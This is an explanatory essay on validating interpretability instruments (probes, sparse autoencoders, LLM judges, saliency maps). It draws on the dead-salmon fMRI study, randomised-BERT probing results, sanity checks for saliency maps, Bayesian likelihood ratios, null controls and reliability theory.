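# Unvalidated measurement tools in interpretability research: what they do to conclusions, and how to validate them first

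## What an unvalidated instrument does to a conclusion

Interpretability research is the branch of machine learning that studies what information a neural network holds while it processes an input, and which internal steps produce its output. Even a small model produces thousands of numbers for a single sentence, and nobody can read them directly. Researchers therefore use instruments, which are procedures that turn a network's internal numbers or its outputs into a score, a label or a description. When someone reports that a model "represents" the sentiment of a film review, the evidence is usually the result of such an instrument, and whether the report is credible depends on whether the instrument responds to sentiment.

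Neuroscience met the same problem earlier. In its best-known example, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what each person was feeling. Functional MRI (fMRI) records a signal related to blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue, called voxels, and the analyst tests each voxel for a change. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 showed a significant difference between the photo and rest periods at a threshold of p < 0.001, and several of these were clustered inside the brain cavity. At that threshold, about one voxel in a thousand passes by chance, so 8,064 tests on pure noise should produce around eight false positives. When the team corrected for the number of tests, no voxel was significant, even at a very lenient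 threshold of 0.25.

The analysis compared photos with rest, never one emotion with another, so the common retelling that the scan found regions predictive of social emotions overstates the result. When Bennett, Baird and colleagues published the study as a journal article under nearly the same title, they added a count of how often researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. In 2008, 193 of 260 fMRI studies in the journal *NeuroImage* had done so, and at one conference poster session 9 of 42 researchers had.

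Maxime Méloux and colleagues repeated the exercise on a neural network in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the programme of the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. They used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, but set its weights at random, so it had learned nothing. They fed it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and averaged its internal numbers over each sentence. They then correlated each of the main directions of variation at every layer with the label. Some of the correlations had p < 0.05. They also trained a simple classifier on each layer to predict the label, and it did better than guessing.

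The correlations have the same flaw as the salmon result. Méloux and colleagues deliberately left out the correction for multiple comparisons and do not expect the correlations to survive it. The classifier is a harder case. In a larger run with 1,000 sentences, Méloux and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on the real, pretrained BERT and on randomised copies of it. Every layer of the real model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer differed detectably from the random copies. This is probably because a random network still turns different words into different numbers, so the average over a sentence keeps a trace of which words were in it, and a review containing "awful" is usually negative. The accuracy was real, in that sentiment can be recovered from those numbers, but it does not support the claim that the network has learned to represent sentiment.

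### The instruments

Activations are the vectors of numbers that a network computes internally while processing an input. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes one vector per token at each layer. Recording activations involves little interpretation. Most of it comes from what the researcher does with them next.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations, like the classifier in the BERT experiment. The researcher collects texts with known labels, such as true and false statements, and records an activation vector *h* for each. Fitting the probe means finding weights *w* and an offset *b* such that *w·h + b* is high for one label and low for the other. Researchers usually score the probe by its accuracy on texts not used in the fitting. High accuracy shows that the activations carry enough information to separate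 those two sets of texts, while the probe's name, such as "truth" or "deception", comes from the person who chose the labels.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained, without labels, to rebuild activations from a few active units out of a large dictionary. Its encoder computes a value for every unit from *h*, and most of these values are zero. Its decoder approximates *h* by adding up the directions of the remaining units, each weighted by its value. A unit, together with its direction and the inputs that activate it, is called a latent. Researchers read the texts that activate a latent and, if all of them mention bridges, call it the bridge latent. But the SAE is trained for accurate, sparse reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee that a latent matches anything the model itself uses.

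An LLM judge is a large language model that grades or classifies texts in place of a human rater. The researcher writes instructions, such as "decide whether this answer is a refusal", attaches the text and records the model's verdict. Researchers also use language models as explainers, which write a description of a latent based on the texts that activate it. In both roles, the instrument is itself a network whose workings nobody fully understands.

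### Construct, validity and reliability

Psychologists have long had terms for this situation because they also measure things that nobody can observe directly. The construct is the property an instrument is supposed to measure, such as extraversion for a questionnaire, or "deception" or "a feature the model uses" for a probe or an SAE. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the instrument's output as a measure of the construct. Flake and Fried (2020), in *Measurement Schmeasurement*, call gathering that evidence construct validation and describe it as a difficult and necessary part of research. Reliability is how consistently the instrument gives the same result across repeated measurements.

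The Association for Psychological Science's *Measurement Matters* gives the example of Paul, who scores high on an extraversion questionnaire, leading the reader to conclude that he is very extraverted. That conclusion requires a theory behind the questions, acceptable statistical behaviour of the scale, and relations to other measures that match the theory's predictions. Psychologists often don't check for these. The article also describes a review in which reviewers counted 433 scales in 35 papers from a leading social psychology journal. About half of the scales had no citation to a validation study. For many, the only evidence was Cronbach's alpha, which reflects how well a scale's items agree with one another.

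Such a coefficient measures reliability, which is easy to achieve. If a researcher retrained the sentiment probe on the random BERT with a different split of the sentences, the accuracy would probably be close to what it was before. Fifty repeats could produce a tight error bar, but that would show only that the measurement is stable. Low reliability does limit validity, though. In the field trials for the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, clinicians' agreement on major depression had a coefficient of 0.28, and a label that raters agree on so little cannot track anything closely.

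An instrument's validity also depends on the claim it is used to support. The probe on the random BERT is a good measure of whether a linear classifier can recover sentiment from the activations, but a bad measure of whether training gave the network a representation of sentiment. Méloux and colleagues list this mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim made as a separate failure mode from sampling noise and missing corrections, problems that more data or better statistics can address.

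### From a reading to a conclusion

So a high score does not support a conclusion by itself. It needs a second premise, that the instrument scores high where the construct is present and seldom does where it is absent. (The evidence for that premise comes from further measurements, which someone could question in turn.) Bayes' rule shows how much work the second premise does. Let *C* stand for "the construct is present" and *E* for "the instrument gave a high score". Then

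P(C | E) / P(not C | E) = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

The left side is the odds on the conclusion after the reading. The first factor on the right is the odds before it, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a high score in real cases divided by its probability in null cases, where the construct is absent. The reading affects the odds only through this ratio. If a high score is nearly certain in real cases but just as certain in null ones, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

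If an instrument scores high in 90% of real cases and 85% of null cases (the figures are invented), the likelihood ratio for a high score is 0.90 / 0.85, or about 1.06. For someone who thought the conclusion 50% likely, a high score raises the odds from 1 to 1.06 and the probability to 51.4%. If a second instrument scores high in 90% of real cases but only 10% of null cases, the ratio is 9 and the probability rises to 90%. Both instruments have a sensitivity (the proportion of real cases that score high) of 90%, but their specificity (the proportion of null cases that do not score high) is 15% for the first and 90% for the second. A researcher who applies them only to cases where the construct is expected will see the same high scores from both.

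If nobody has tested an instrument, we don't know how often it gives high scores in null cases. Suppose a reader thinks 10% and 85% are equally likely. The average is 47.5%, so the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.475, and a high score raises a prior of 50% to about 65%.

| Instrument | High score in real cases | High score in null cases | Likelihood ratio | From a prior of 10% | From a prior of 50% |
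|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested, discriminates well | 90% | 10% | 9.0 | 50% | 90% |
| Tested, barely discriminates | 90% | 85% | 1.06 | 10.5% | 51.4% |
| Untested, even odds on the two above | 90% | 47.5% on average | 1.89 | 17% | 65% |

Surprising claims about models start from low priors. In the column for a 10% prior, even the good instrument raises the probability of such a claim only to 50%.

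Repeating the measurement helps only a little. Suppose the untested instrument gives five high scores in a row on the same case, and assume, generously, that chance errors are independent from one reading to the next. The probability that the conclusion is true rises from 65% after the first reading to 73% after the fifth. It rises so little because a bad instrument would also produce a run of high scores. If the errors are not independent, because the same cue drives every reading, the second to fifth readings add nothing. One successful check of the instrument would have raised the probability after a single reading to 90%.

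Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments*, model this choice in general form. They compare measuring a single consequence of a hypothesis repeatedly, measuring several different consequences, supporting the instrument's reliability with theory, and calibrating the instrument. François Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected that they treat an unreliable source as a randomiser, whose reports have no connection with the truth. That assumption fits interpretability badly. The probe on the random BERT responded consistently to something in the input, most likely the choice of words, so its error would replicate and look like a finding.

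### What it means to invalidate a conclusion

When a check shows that an instrument does not track its construct, the conclusion loses the support of that instrument's reading, but it is not refuted. In the formula, a likelihood ratio that everyone took to be 9 turns out to be close to 1, and the probability falls back to the level supported by the rest of the evidence. A reading counts against a conclusion only if the ratio is below 1, which means high scores are more common where the construct is absent, and a failed check seldom shows that.

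Suppose a team claims that a model has an internal representation of sentiment. Their evidence is that a probe scores high, which they assume has a likelihood ratio of 9, and that changing the activations along some direction changes the tone of the model's output, which has a ratio of 4. If the prior is 50% and the two pieces of evidence are independent, the claim has a probability of 97%. Then somebody runs the probe on random networks and finds that its ratio is 1.06. The probability drops to 81%, and nearly all the remaining support comes from the second experiment. If the probe had been the only evidence, the probability would have dropped to 51%.

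If the team used the probe to pick the direction for the second experiment, the two results are not fully independent, and a reader has to work out how much of the second would hold if the probe were invalid. The same problem arises when an SAE supplies a latent, a language model writes its description, and an LLM judge rates how well the description fits.

The salmon scan is a fair guide to how much a measurement failure puts in doubt. Bennett and colleagues wrote that an unknown quantity of the results from uncorrected fMRI studies may be false positives. The scan did not show that fMRI detects nothing in living people, or that the uncorrected studies of 2008 were wrong. Many of their effects may well have been real, but a reader could not tell which from the uncorrected statistics alone.

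An untested instrument differs from one that has failed a test, though critics often treat them alike. Flake and Fried use the term "questionable measurement practices" for decisions by researchers that raise doubts about the validity of a measure, and so about the study's conclusions. Flake stresses in *Next Generation Methodological Reform* that such practices amount to a lack of information and are not a sign of fraud. Using an untested instrument is one such practice. Its readings have some value, which depends on how often instruments of its type prove valid. A failed test is evidence against the instrument, at least for the claim and setting tested.

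The record gives little reason to trust an untested interpretability instrument. Méloux and colleagues cite published cases in which probes, SAEs, feature-attribution maps (which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered) and circuit-finding methods all produced plausible explanations of random networks. Nobody has a proper failure rate, and these cases are not a random sample, because researchers look for failures where they suspect them. If four instruments in five were of the 85% kind, a high score would raise a prior of 50% to only 56%. It is therefore sensible to state the doubt and run the test, which takes little compute for many instruments. Several of the randomised comparisons that Méloux and colleagues recommend need a single pass through the model or less.

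### Wentworth's two laws

John Wentworth's essay *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring* presents a more pessimistic view that is popular among AI safety researchers. When Wentworth was a data scientist at a startup, his team tested many versions of a sign-up page to learn what users cared about. He later found that server delay affected sign-ups far more than anything they had tested on purpose, and that some of their biggest results came from changes that happened to hide the delay. (Wentworth says in a footnote that he made up the essay's figures.) The essay's title is his First Law of Experiment Design, which he draws from this and other experiments. His Second Law offers a remedy: "if you measure enough different stuff, you might figure out what you're actually measuring."

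The First Law as worded is too strong. It rests on one man's recollection that a very large majority of his experiments went this way, plus a handful of anecdotes. It is more useful as a default suspicion, which puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that an instrument tracks its construct. The BERT probe is an example of why that proof is needed.

Another objection is that the laws are about causal inference rather than measurement, despite the essay's title. Measurement error means that the recorded value differs from the true one, but in the startup story the sign-up counts were, as far as anyone knows, correct. The team was wrong about the cause because a third variable had changed along with the one they were studying. Statisticians call this confounding, and Wentworth himself writes that the problem is confounders.

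The objection is right about the startup, and the distinction matters because confounding requires a better experimental design, while an invalid instrument requires validation. But the two problems are harder to separate when the instrument is trained. A probe learns whatever separates the two labels in its training examples. If all the deceptive examples are also longer than the honest ones, length is a confounder in the data, and the trained probe may measure length instead of deception. The confounder is then part of the instrument and affects every later study that uses it.

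The Second Law has a weakness, as a reader points out in a review below the essay. The more variables researchers measure, the more likely it is that some will correlate by chance. The salmon's 16 active voxels arose this way. A similar problem occurred in a psychology trial of whole-body heating for depression, where the treated group did significantly better than the placebo group on one of four depression scales. According to the Association for Psychological Science, the published paper reported the other three results only in its supplementary materials. Extra measurements help if researchers report all of them and correct for their number.

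Wentworth's best illustration for the Second Law supports a narrower point than the law itself. It is Richard Feynman's story of an experimenter who wanted his rats to learn one rule but found that they followed another, running to the door where the food had been the time before. He made the doors look alike, then changed the smells, then covered the corridor, and the rats still found the door. He finally discovered that they could tell the place by the sound of the floor, and he put the corridor on sand. He identified the cue by removing one suspected cue at a time and checking whether the rats still found the door, which is a good description of how to test a probe.

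The essay adds the corollary that anyone who is sure of measuring exactly what they intended probably knew the answer already, and so learns nothing. Wentworth's example is the college physics lab, where students know what the pendulum should do. He concedes that such an experiment can still show whether the students have messed up the apparatus. Researchers need the same information about an unvalidated instrument, and they can get it by measuring something whose answer they already know.

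## Stating the claim and choosing checks the instrument could fail

Before testing an instrument on cases with known answers, researchers have to decide which question those answers should address. The sentiment probe's result on the random BERT was correct for one question and wrong for another. So the first step is to write down, in one sentence, the claim the measurement is meant to support. The second is to choose checks that the instrument would probably fail if that claim were false.

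### Four claims behind one sentence

Suppose a paper reports that "the model represents sentiment in layer 6". A reader could interpret this claim in four ways, each of which usually needs more evidence than the one before.

The weakest reading is that sentiment can be decoded from layer 6, meaning that the label can be predicted better with the activations than without them. A probe's accuracy on new texts tests this directly, and the claim is supported if the probe is more accurate than one fitted to shuffled labels.

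A stronger claim is that training put the information there. Accuracy alone can't support this, as the random BERT showed. The researcher has to run the same instrument on copies of the network with random weights and see how much better the trained one does.

The paper may also be claiming that the model uses the information. A network can carry information that no later step uses, so testing this claim requires intervening on the network. Researchers usually remove or strengthen the direction that the probe found and measure the effect on the output. They compare this with the effect of an equally large change along a random direction.

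The strongest reading of the claim is that the direction in layer 6 represents sentiment itself, not something that usually accompanies it, such as the vocabulary of angry reviewers. An intervention doesn't settle this, because changing a direction that tracks the word "awful" would also change the output. Researchers can test the claim on texts where sentiment and its usual vocabulary don't match, such as a warm review of a film about awful events.

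These claims are ordered by how much evidence they usually need, not by strict logic. A probe could perfectly track sentiment in activations that the model never uses, so its name would be accurate but the claim about use would be false. A study that makes several of these claims therefore needs a check for each.

### Estimands and assumptions

Several 2026 position papers ask researchers to make this step explicit. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) asks authors to name their estimand, the quantity that would answer their question if computed exactly. One estimand is how well a probe can decode a concept. Another is how much the output changes when someone alters the decoded concept, and collecting more data on the first won't provide an estimate of the second. The paper sorts estimands on computer scientist Judea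 Pearl's ladder, which runs from associations through the effects of interventions to counterfactuals (what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different).

Their worked example is refusal. If activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, the researcher may conclude that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may conclude that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that those activations are *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect would hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training). For a single prompt that did get round the training, the counterfactual question is which change in the activations would have made the model refuse it.

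Joshi and colleagues also compare what common instruments show with what people conclude from them. Good reconstruction doesn't establish that an SAE's latents are the model's one true set of concepts, though researchers tend to treat them that way. A written explanation of a latent may predict when the latent activates on new text without showing what the latent does in the model.

Their ladder fits medicine better than it fits neural networks. They call counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This is right for a patient who took a drug, since nobody can go back and withhold it. But a researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed, so an ordinary experiment can test the counterfactual for a given edit. The hard part is knowing whether the edit changed only refusal, which again requires a valid instrument.

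A named estimand also has to be identifiable, meaning that the evidence rules out other values for it. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, so weighing them again won't distinguish them, but a magnet will. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in the texts, no analysis of those texts can show which of the two a direction follows.

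Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose a reporting rule borrowed from econometrics. Authors would state in the abstract whether they are claiming causation or only association, and name the strategy that supports any causal claim. In the main text, they would list their assumptions in a numbered section, give a test, sensitivity analysis or possible refutation for each core assumption, and explain how the conclusions would change if one failed. For activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, the assumptions include that the patched components account for all the causal pathways and that patching doesn't open a normally dormant parallel pathway.

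Lin and Liu's slogan is "Validation is not identification", where validation means a good score on a standard metric, such as a large patching effect. The assumptions matter because such a score can be high for the wrong reason. Lin and Liu describe a 2024 study by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues in which patching along a feature's supposed direction changed the model's behaviour as expected, but so did activating a direction at right angles to it.

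They audited ten well-known papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, six discussed the assumptions in part, and five treated a validation metric as if it were causal support. They chose the papers deliberately and one person coded them, so the counts illustrate a habit but don't measure how common it is. A follow-up on 30 papers also found no such section, but this adds little because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. An abstract seldom reveals whether the paper has a section on assumptions, so the follow-up would probably have found almost none whatever the papers contained.

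A larger survey of papers has a similar weakness. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 11% of 617 papers on explainable AI from 2023 and 2024 formally define what their explanations should achieve. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the papers, and its answers matched human ones in 88% of 25 spot checks spread over many questions. With an error rate of around 12%, the 11% could be mostly mistaken "yes" answers, or the model could have missed many definitions. The paper's survey of 34 researchers and practitioners gives more direct evidence. When asked about a recent project, 38.2% said they had relied on sanity checks, and 23.5% said they had either not evaluated whether the explanation was faithful to the model or assumed it was.

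None of this shows that a paper with a section on assumptions reaches better conclusions, and Lin and Liu concede that such sections could become boilerplate. Stating the claim in one sentence is the easy part of the proposal and probably the most useful, because nobody can choose a check without it.

### Null controls

A null control repeats the measurement where the construct is absent by design. Each null keeps some features of the real measurement and removes the rest, and the features it keeps determine which explanations it can test. If the real score is clearly higher than the null's, those features alone can't explain the real score.

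| Null | What it holds fixed | What it destroys | Rival explanation it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the commonest label | How often each label occurs | Everything else | The score only reflects label frequencies |
| Labels shuffled, probe refitted | Activations, type of probe, number of examples | The link between texts and labels | The probe is flexible enough to fit anything |
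| All weights random | Architecture, texts, labels, type of probe | Everything the network learned | The input and the architecture are enough |
| Random weights above trained embeddings | The same, plus the learned word vectors | What the later layers learned | The word vectors are enough |
| Random direction of the same length | Trained model, layer, size of the change | The choice of direction | Any disturbance of that size has this effect |

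(Embeddings are the vectors that a language model looks up for each token before its layers start to process the text.)

Shuffled labels also guard against selection, but only if each shuffled run repeats the selection. A researcher who tried twelve layers and reported the best one has to pick the best of twelve in every shuffled run too. A variant for probes, the control task, replaces the real labels with an arbitrary label for each word, which the probe can still learn by memorizing.

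Random directions are a weak null in many models. Activations tend to vary along relatively few directions, and a random direction mostly has little overlap with them, so shifting activations along it may barely change the output. A direction found in the same way for an unrelated concept is a fairer comparison.

### The randomisation test

One random network isn't enough for a comparison, because random networks differ from one another. The randomisation test handles this by counting. The researcher computes the score on the real network and on *B* randomised ones, and counts the number *b* of randomised networks that score at least as high as the real one. The p-value is

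p = (1 + b) / (1 + B)

With 99 random networks, of which 4 match or beat the real score, p = (1 + 4) / (1 + 99) = 0.05. If the real network were another draw from the same pool, it would be equally likely to occupy any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it would have a 5% chance of landing in the top five. The added 1s count the real network. Without them, a network that beat all 99 would get a p-value of zero, which 99 comparisons can't justify.

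A p-value does not measure the size of the difference. If 99 random networks all score between 70% and 71% and the trained one scores 72%, p is 0.01, yet training has added at most two percentage points.

Méloux and colleagues applied this test to three probing tasks, with 20 randomised networks in each. On the film-review task, the trained BERT beat guessing at every layer but did not beat the randomised networks at any layer. Guessing is too easy a null here because it controls for almost nothing. Beating it rules out only the claim that the activations contain no trace of sentiment, which hardly anyone would have believed, since a review's words usually indicate its sentiment.

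But the test doesn't show that training added nothing. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a layer could pass the usual 0.05 threshold only by beating all 20. If even one random network does as well by chance, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095. Méloux and colleagues also saw the gap between trained and random networks widen in the later layers. BERT has 12 layers, and a simple correction for 12 tests would require p-values below about 0.0042, which takes at least 239 random networks. That many is practical for a model of this size because the random networks need no training.

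A trained network can also pass this test. When the probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, in 500 sentences, the middle layers of the trained BERT still did significantly better than the random networks. The effects were much smaller than against a baseline that always predicts the most common tag. Parts of speech depend on context more than the overall tone of a review does, which may be why randomly mixing the words came less close to matching the trained network here.

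For the third task, Méloux and colleagues tried to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model, as it read their names. This time they randomised the layers but kept the trained embeddings, which already contained some geography. The trained model's final layers still did better than the randomised ones. This null suits the claim that the later layers add something to what the embeddings hold. It would be too strict for the claim that training gave the model geographic information, because the embeddings are also a product of training. A model that had stored all its geography in them could fail the test even though the claim was true.

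### The saliency-map checks

The best-known use of random networks as a null is in testing saliency maps, which colour each pixel of an image by how much it supposedly mattered to a classifier's decision. The simplest method computes the gradient, which is how much the score for the chosen class would change with a small change in each pixel. Guided Backpropagation modifies this calculation by setting negative values to zero at certain steps on the way back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer to produce a coarse map that highlights a region, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that map by the Guided Backpropagation map.

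Researchers had often judged these methods by whether the maps looked sensible. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on the network. They replaced the learned weights of Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, with random ones. They did this in 17 stages, starting at the output, until no learned weights remained, and recomputed the maps at each stage. They did the same with smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothes.

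Randomizing the network changed the gradient and Grad-CAM maps, but the Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network was randomized. Someone looking at a Guided Backpropagation map of a bird could not have told whether it came from a working classifier or one with random weights.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the training set. Such a network can only guess on new images, because shuffled labels leave no rule to learn. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as relevant to the network's decision.

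They compared these maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp transitions without using a classifier. The two looked strikingly similar. A toy network with a single 3×3 filter helps explain why. In this network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. The pattern of active units is the same throughout a uniform area, so the gradient is too. The pattern changes at an edge, so the edge shows up in the map even if the filter is random.

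Integrated gradients adds up gradients as the image fades in from a blank, then multiplies the result by the image. The outline of the bird stayed visible after several stages of randomisation, and the maps remained similar to the originals when the comparison ignored the sign of each pixel's value. When the comparison kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The outline remained because multiplying by the image leaves the picture visible in the map, whatever the gradients are.

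Guided Backpropagation maps of ordinary photographs therefore can't support claims about what a network learned in training. The network may well have relied on the regions its map highlights, but the map isn't evidence that it did.

### When the check is at fault

The test works only if a good map would change when the network becomes random. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) pointed out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that whether it does depends on the task. In a picture of a single handwritten digit, the correct map for a trained network highlights the digit. A random network also responds mostly to the digit, since there is nothing else in the picture, so a perfect method could produce similar maps for both networks. The task is a confounder because it affects both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher tests it on.

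They built tasks where the correct map for a trained network would differ from that for a random one. In one task, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit image, and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the addition. Each reached 99% accuracy, which required using the relevant object. In another task, they pasted two small photographs together, for example an espresso and a baboon. The label always came from a fixed group of five classes that included the espresso. On these tasks, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and produced different maps for trained and random networks.

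This refutes the general claim that Guided Backpropagation maps are independent of the model. The evidence is a comparison of example maps by eye. Adebayo and colleagues had good reason to distrust such comparisons, but this one is safer because the correct map is known. The original finding still holds for ordinary photographs. A map that would look the same with or without training can't be used to tell a trained model from an untrained one, even if the photographs cause the similarity.

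The architecture matters too. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* with ResNet-34, which has skip connections that copy activations past a layer unchanged. When they randomised a single layer, the network's scores for its 1,000 classes still correlated with the original scores. The model had hardly changed, so a faithful map should hardly have changed either. They add that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the procedure, so a pixel that those layers ignore will stay irrelevant whatever happens above them. That argument does not apply to the final stage of the 2018 experiment, where every layer was random and the Guided Backpropagation maps still looked the same.

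Binder and colleagues also found that passing the randomisation test proves little. The structural similarity index, a common measure of how alike two maps are, depends on how their pixel values vary together. If a method produced pure noise, its maps before and after randomisation would be unrelated, so it would get an almost perfect result. Noisy methods such as the plain gradient benefit from this. When Binder and colleagues blurred parts of the image to see which pixels affected the classifier's output, Guided Backpropagation predicted the effects better than the gradient did, although it had done worse on the randomisation test.

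The choice of similarity measure can reverse the conclusion about whether a map changed, so a researcher who picks the measure after seeing the maps can get either answer. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a map that, after randomisation, had a cosine similarity to the original of 0.963, out of a maximum of 1. But its top-ranked tenth of the image overlapped with the original top tenth by only 0.109, where chance would give 0.10. Cosine similarity is high for almost any two smooth maps with no negative values. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), two methods that score whole patches of an image kept a correlation of about 0.86 in the shape of their maps, although their ranking of the pixels changed a lot. The patch borders come from the image, so no change to the network could move them.

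Researchers still use the test, and these objections help in interpreting their results. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop-disease detection, applied it to SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. On 40 images, the maps' correlation with the originals was 0.75 after the authors randomised the final classifier and 0.26 after they randomised the whole network. They conclude that SmoothGrad partly fails and that low-level image structure determines much of the map. But if the maps depended only on the image, as an edge detector's output does, the correlation would have stayed near 1 even with a fully random network. The figures fit better with a method that depends mostly on what the lower layers learned.

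### Known-answer tests and surface baselines

Yona and Greenfeld built known-answer tests, tasks where they knew in advance which object a correct map should highlight. A null control checks that an instrument doesn't report the construct when it is absent. An instrument that returns noise passes that check but fails a known-answer test, which checks whether the instrument finds the construct when it is present.

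Researchers need to set the pass mark before they see the result. *AllotNet* (2026) describes a model that estimates how people weigh seven criteria when they allocate humanitarian aid. Its developers tested it on an artificial population whose preferences they had written, and fixed every threshold before training. For example, the recovered weights had to have a rank correlation of at least 0.85 with the planted ones, and the top three criteria had to be identical. They also warn that a result of "8/8" covers only the eight checks they had coded, not every conclusion in the specification. A threshold fixed in advance can still be lenient. The model counted as having found the hidden groups in the population if its grouping reached an agreement index of only 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

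Researchers usually plant simple, clear-cut answers. An instrument that finds a rectangle planted next to a digit may still miss a cue spread over the whole image, so passing this kind of test supports using the instrument on natural cases only to the extent that they resemble the planted ones.

A surface baseline is a simple rule or classifier that uses only superficial cues. For the sentiment probe, it could be a count of words such as "awful" and "wonderful", and for saliency maps it is the edge detector. If the baseline does as well as the instrument, the instrument's score gives no reason to think the instrument responds to anything deeper. It may still respond to the construct, because the cue and the construct may coincide in that dataset, so the researcher needs to test it on examples where they differ.

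Baselines and nulls work well together. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for inspecting weather and climate models, compares a trained model's explanation map with those of models randomised with five different seeds, and compares both with the raw input. If the trained model's map resembles both the randomised models' maps and the input, the method is probably copying the input. If the trained and randomised models' maps resemble each other but not the input, the architecture is a more likely source.

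### Repeated measurement and reliability

Repeating a measurement after changing something that should not matter, such as the random seed or the sample of texts, tests whether the result stays the same. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) combines this check with a null control for language models that analyse a dataset and score how strongly it supports a "yes" to some question. The average score over many runs has to exceed the midpoint of the scale, and the scores on real data have to differ from those on noise. An agent that gives high scores whatever the data would pass the first requirement but fail the second.

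Classical test theory, which psychologists developed for exams and questionnaires, turns stability into a number. It treats an observed score *X* as the sum of a true score *T* and an error *E* that varies from one repetition to the next. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from the true scores:

reliability = var(T) / [var(T) + var(E)]

A researcher can estimate reliability by scoring the same items twice and correlating the two sets of scores, provided the errors are independent and equally large both times. *Measurement Validity*, an online specification for interpretability research from May 2026, sets a minimum of 0.7 and states that anything lower contributes more noise than signal. However, errors contribute more variance than true scores only below 0.5, according to the formula. At 0.7, true scores account for more than twice as much variance as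 errors.

Low reliability makes real relationships look weaker. Suppose a researcher compares a probe's scores *X* with human ratings *Y* of the same texts. If the errors in both are independent of each other and of the true scores, they add nothing on average to the covariance of *X* and *Y*, but they do increase the spread of each. A correlation is the covariance divided by the two spreads, so it shrinks:

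observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

If the true correlation is 0.6 and the reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.8, the observed correlation is 0.6 × √0.4, or about 0.38. Someone who saw only 0.38 might dismiss a probe whose main fault was noise. Dividing by √0.4 recovers 0.6, but only if the errors are independent. If the probe and the human raters both tend to give longer texts higher scores, the observed correlation may be too high, and the correction will inflate it further.

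The formula also implies that an instrument with a reliability of 0.5 could correlate with the construct at no more than √0.5, or about 0.71, even if the true scores matched the construct perfectly.

High reliability does not guarantee that an instrument measures what it is meant to, because the "true score" in this theory is only the average the instrument would give over endless repetitions, which includes every error that repeats. For example, if 10% of the variance in a deception probe's scores came from deception, 80% from text length and 10% from noise, with the three independent of one another, the probe would have a high reliability of 0.9. Its correlation with deception would be only √0.1, or about 0.32. Averaging over many repetitions would remove the noise and bring the reliability close to 1, but the correlation with deception would rise only to about 0.33.

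## Checking what a probe's accuracy shows

A probe can reach high accuracy in several ways, so the accuracy alone doesn't establish much about the network.

In part-of-speech tagging, for example, the probe predicts the tag that a human annotator gave each word in a sentence. If there are 45 tags, a linear probe computes 45 scores, *Ah + b*, from the word's activation vector *h* and turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts *A* and *b* to reduce the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log *p* over the training words, where *p* is the probability the probe gave the correct tag. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe has one or more layers of hidden units between *h* and the scores, so it can learn rules that no weighted sum can express.

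High accuracy may come from the representation, if the network separates nouns and verbs into different regions of activation space. It may also come from the probe's capacity. An MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units has around a million weights, enough to learn the usual tags of thousands of words, as long as each word can be identified from the activations. High accuracy may also come from the input, as it probably did with the random BERT. A word like "the" has the same tag almost everywhere, so a probe can predict tags well from any vector that preserves the word's identity.

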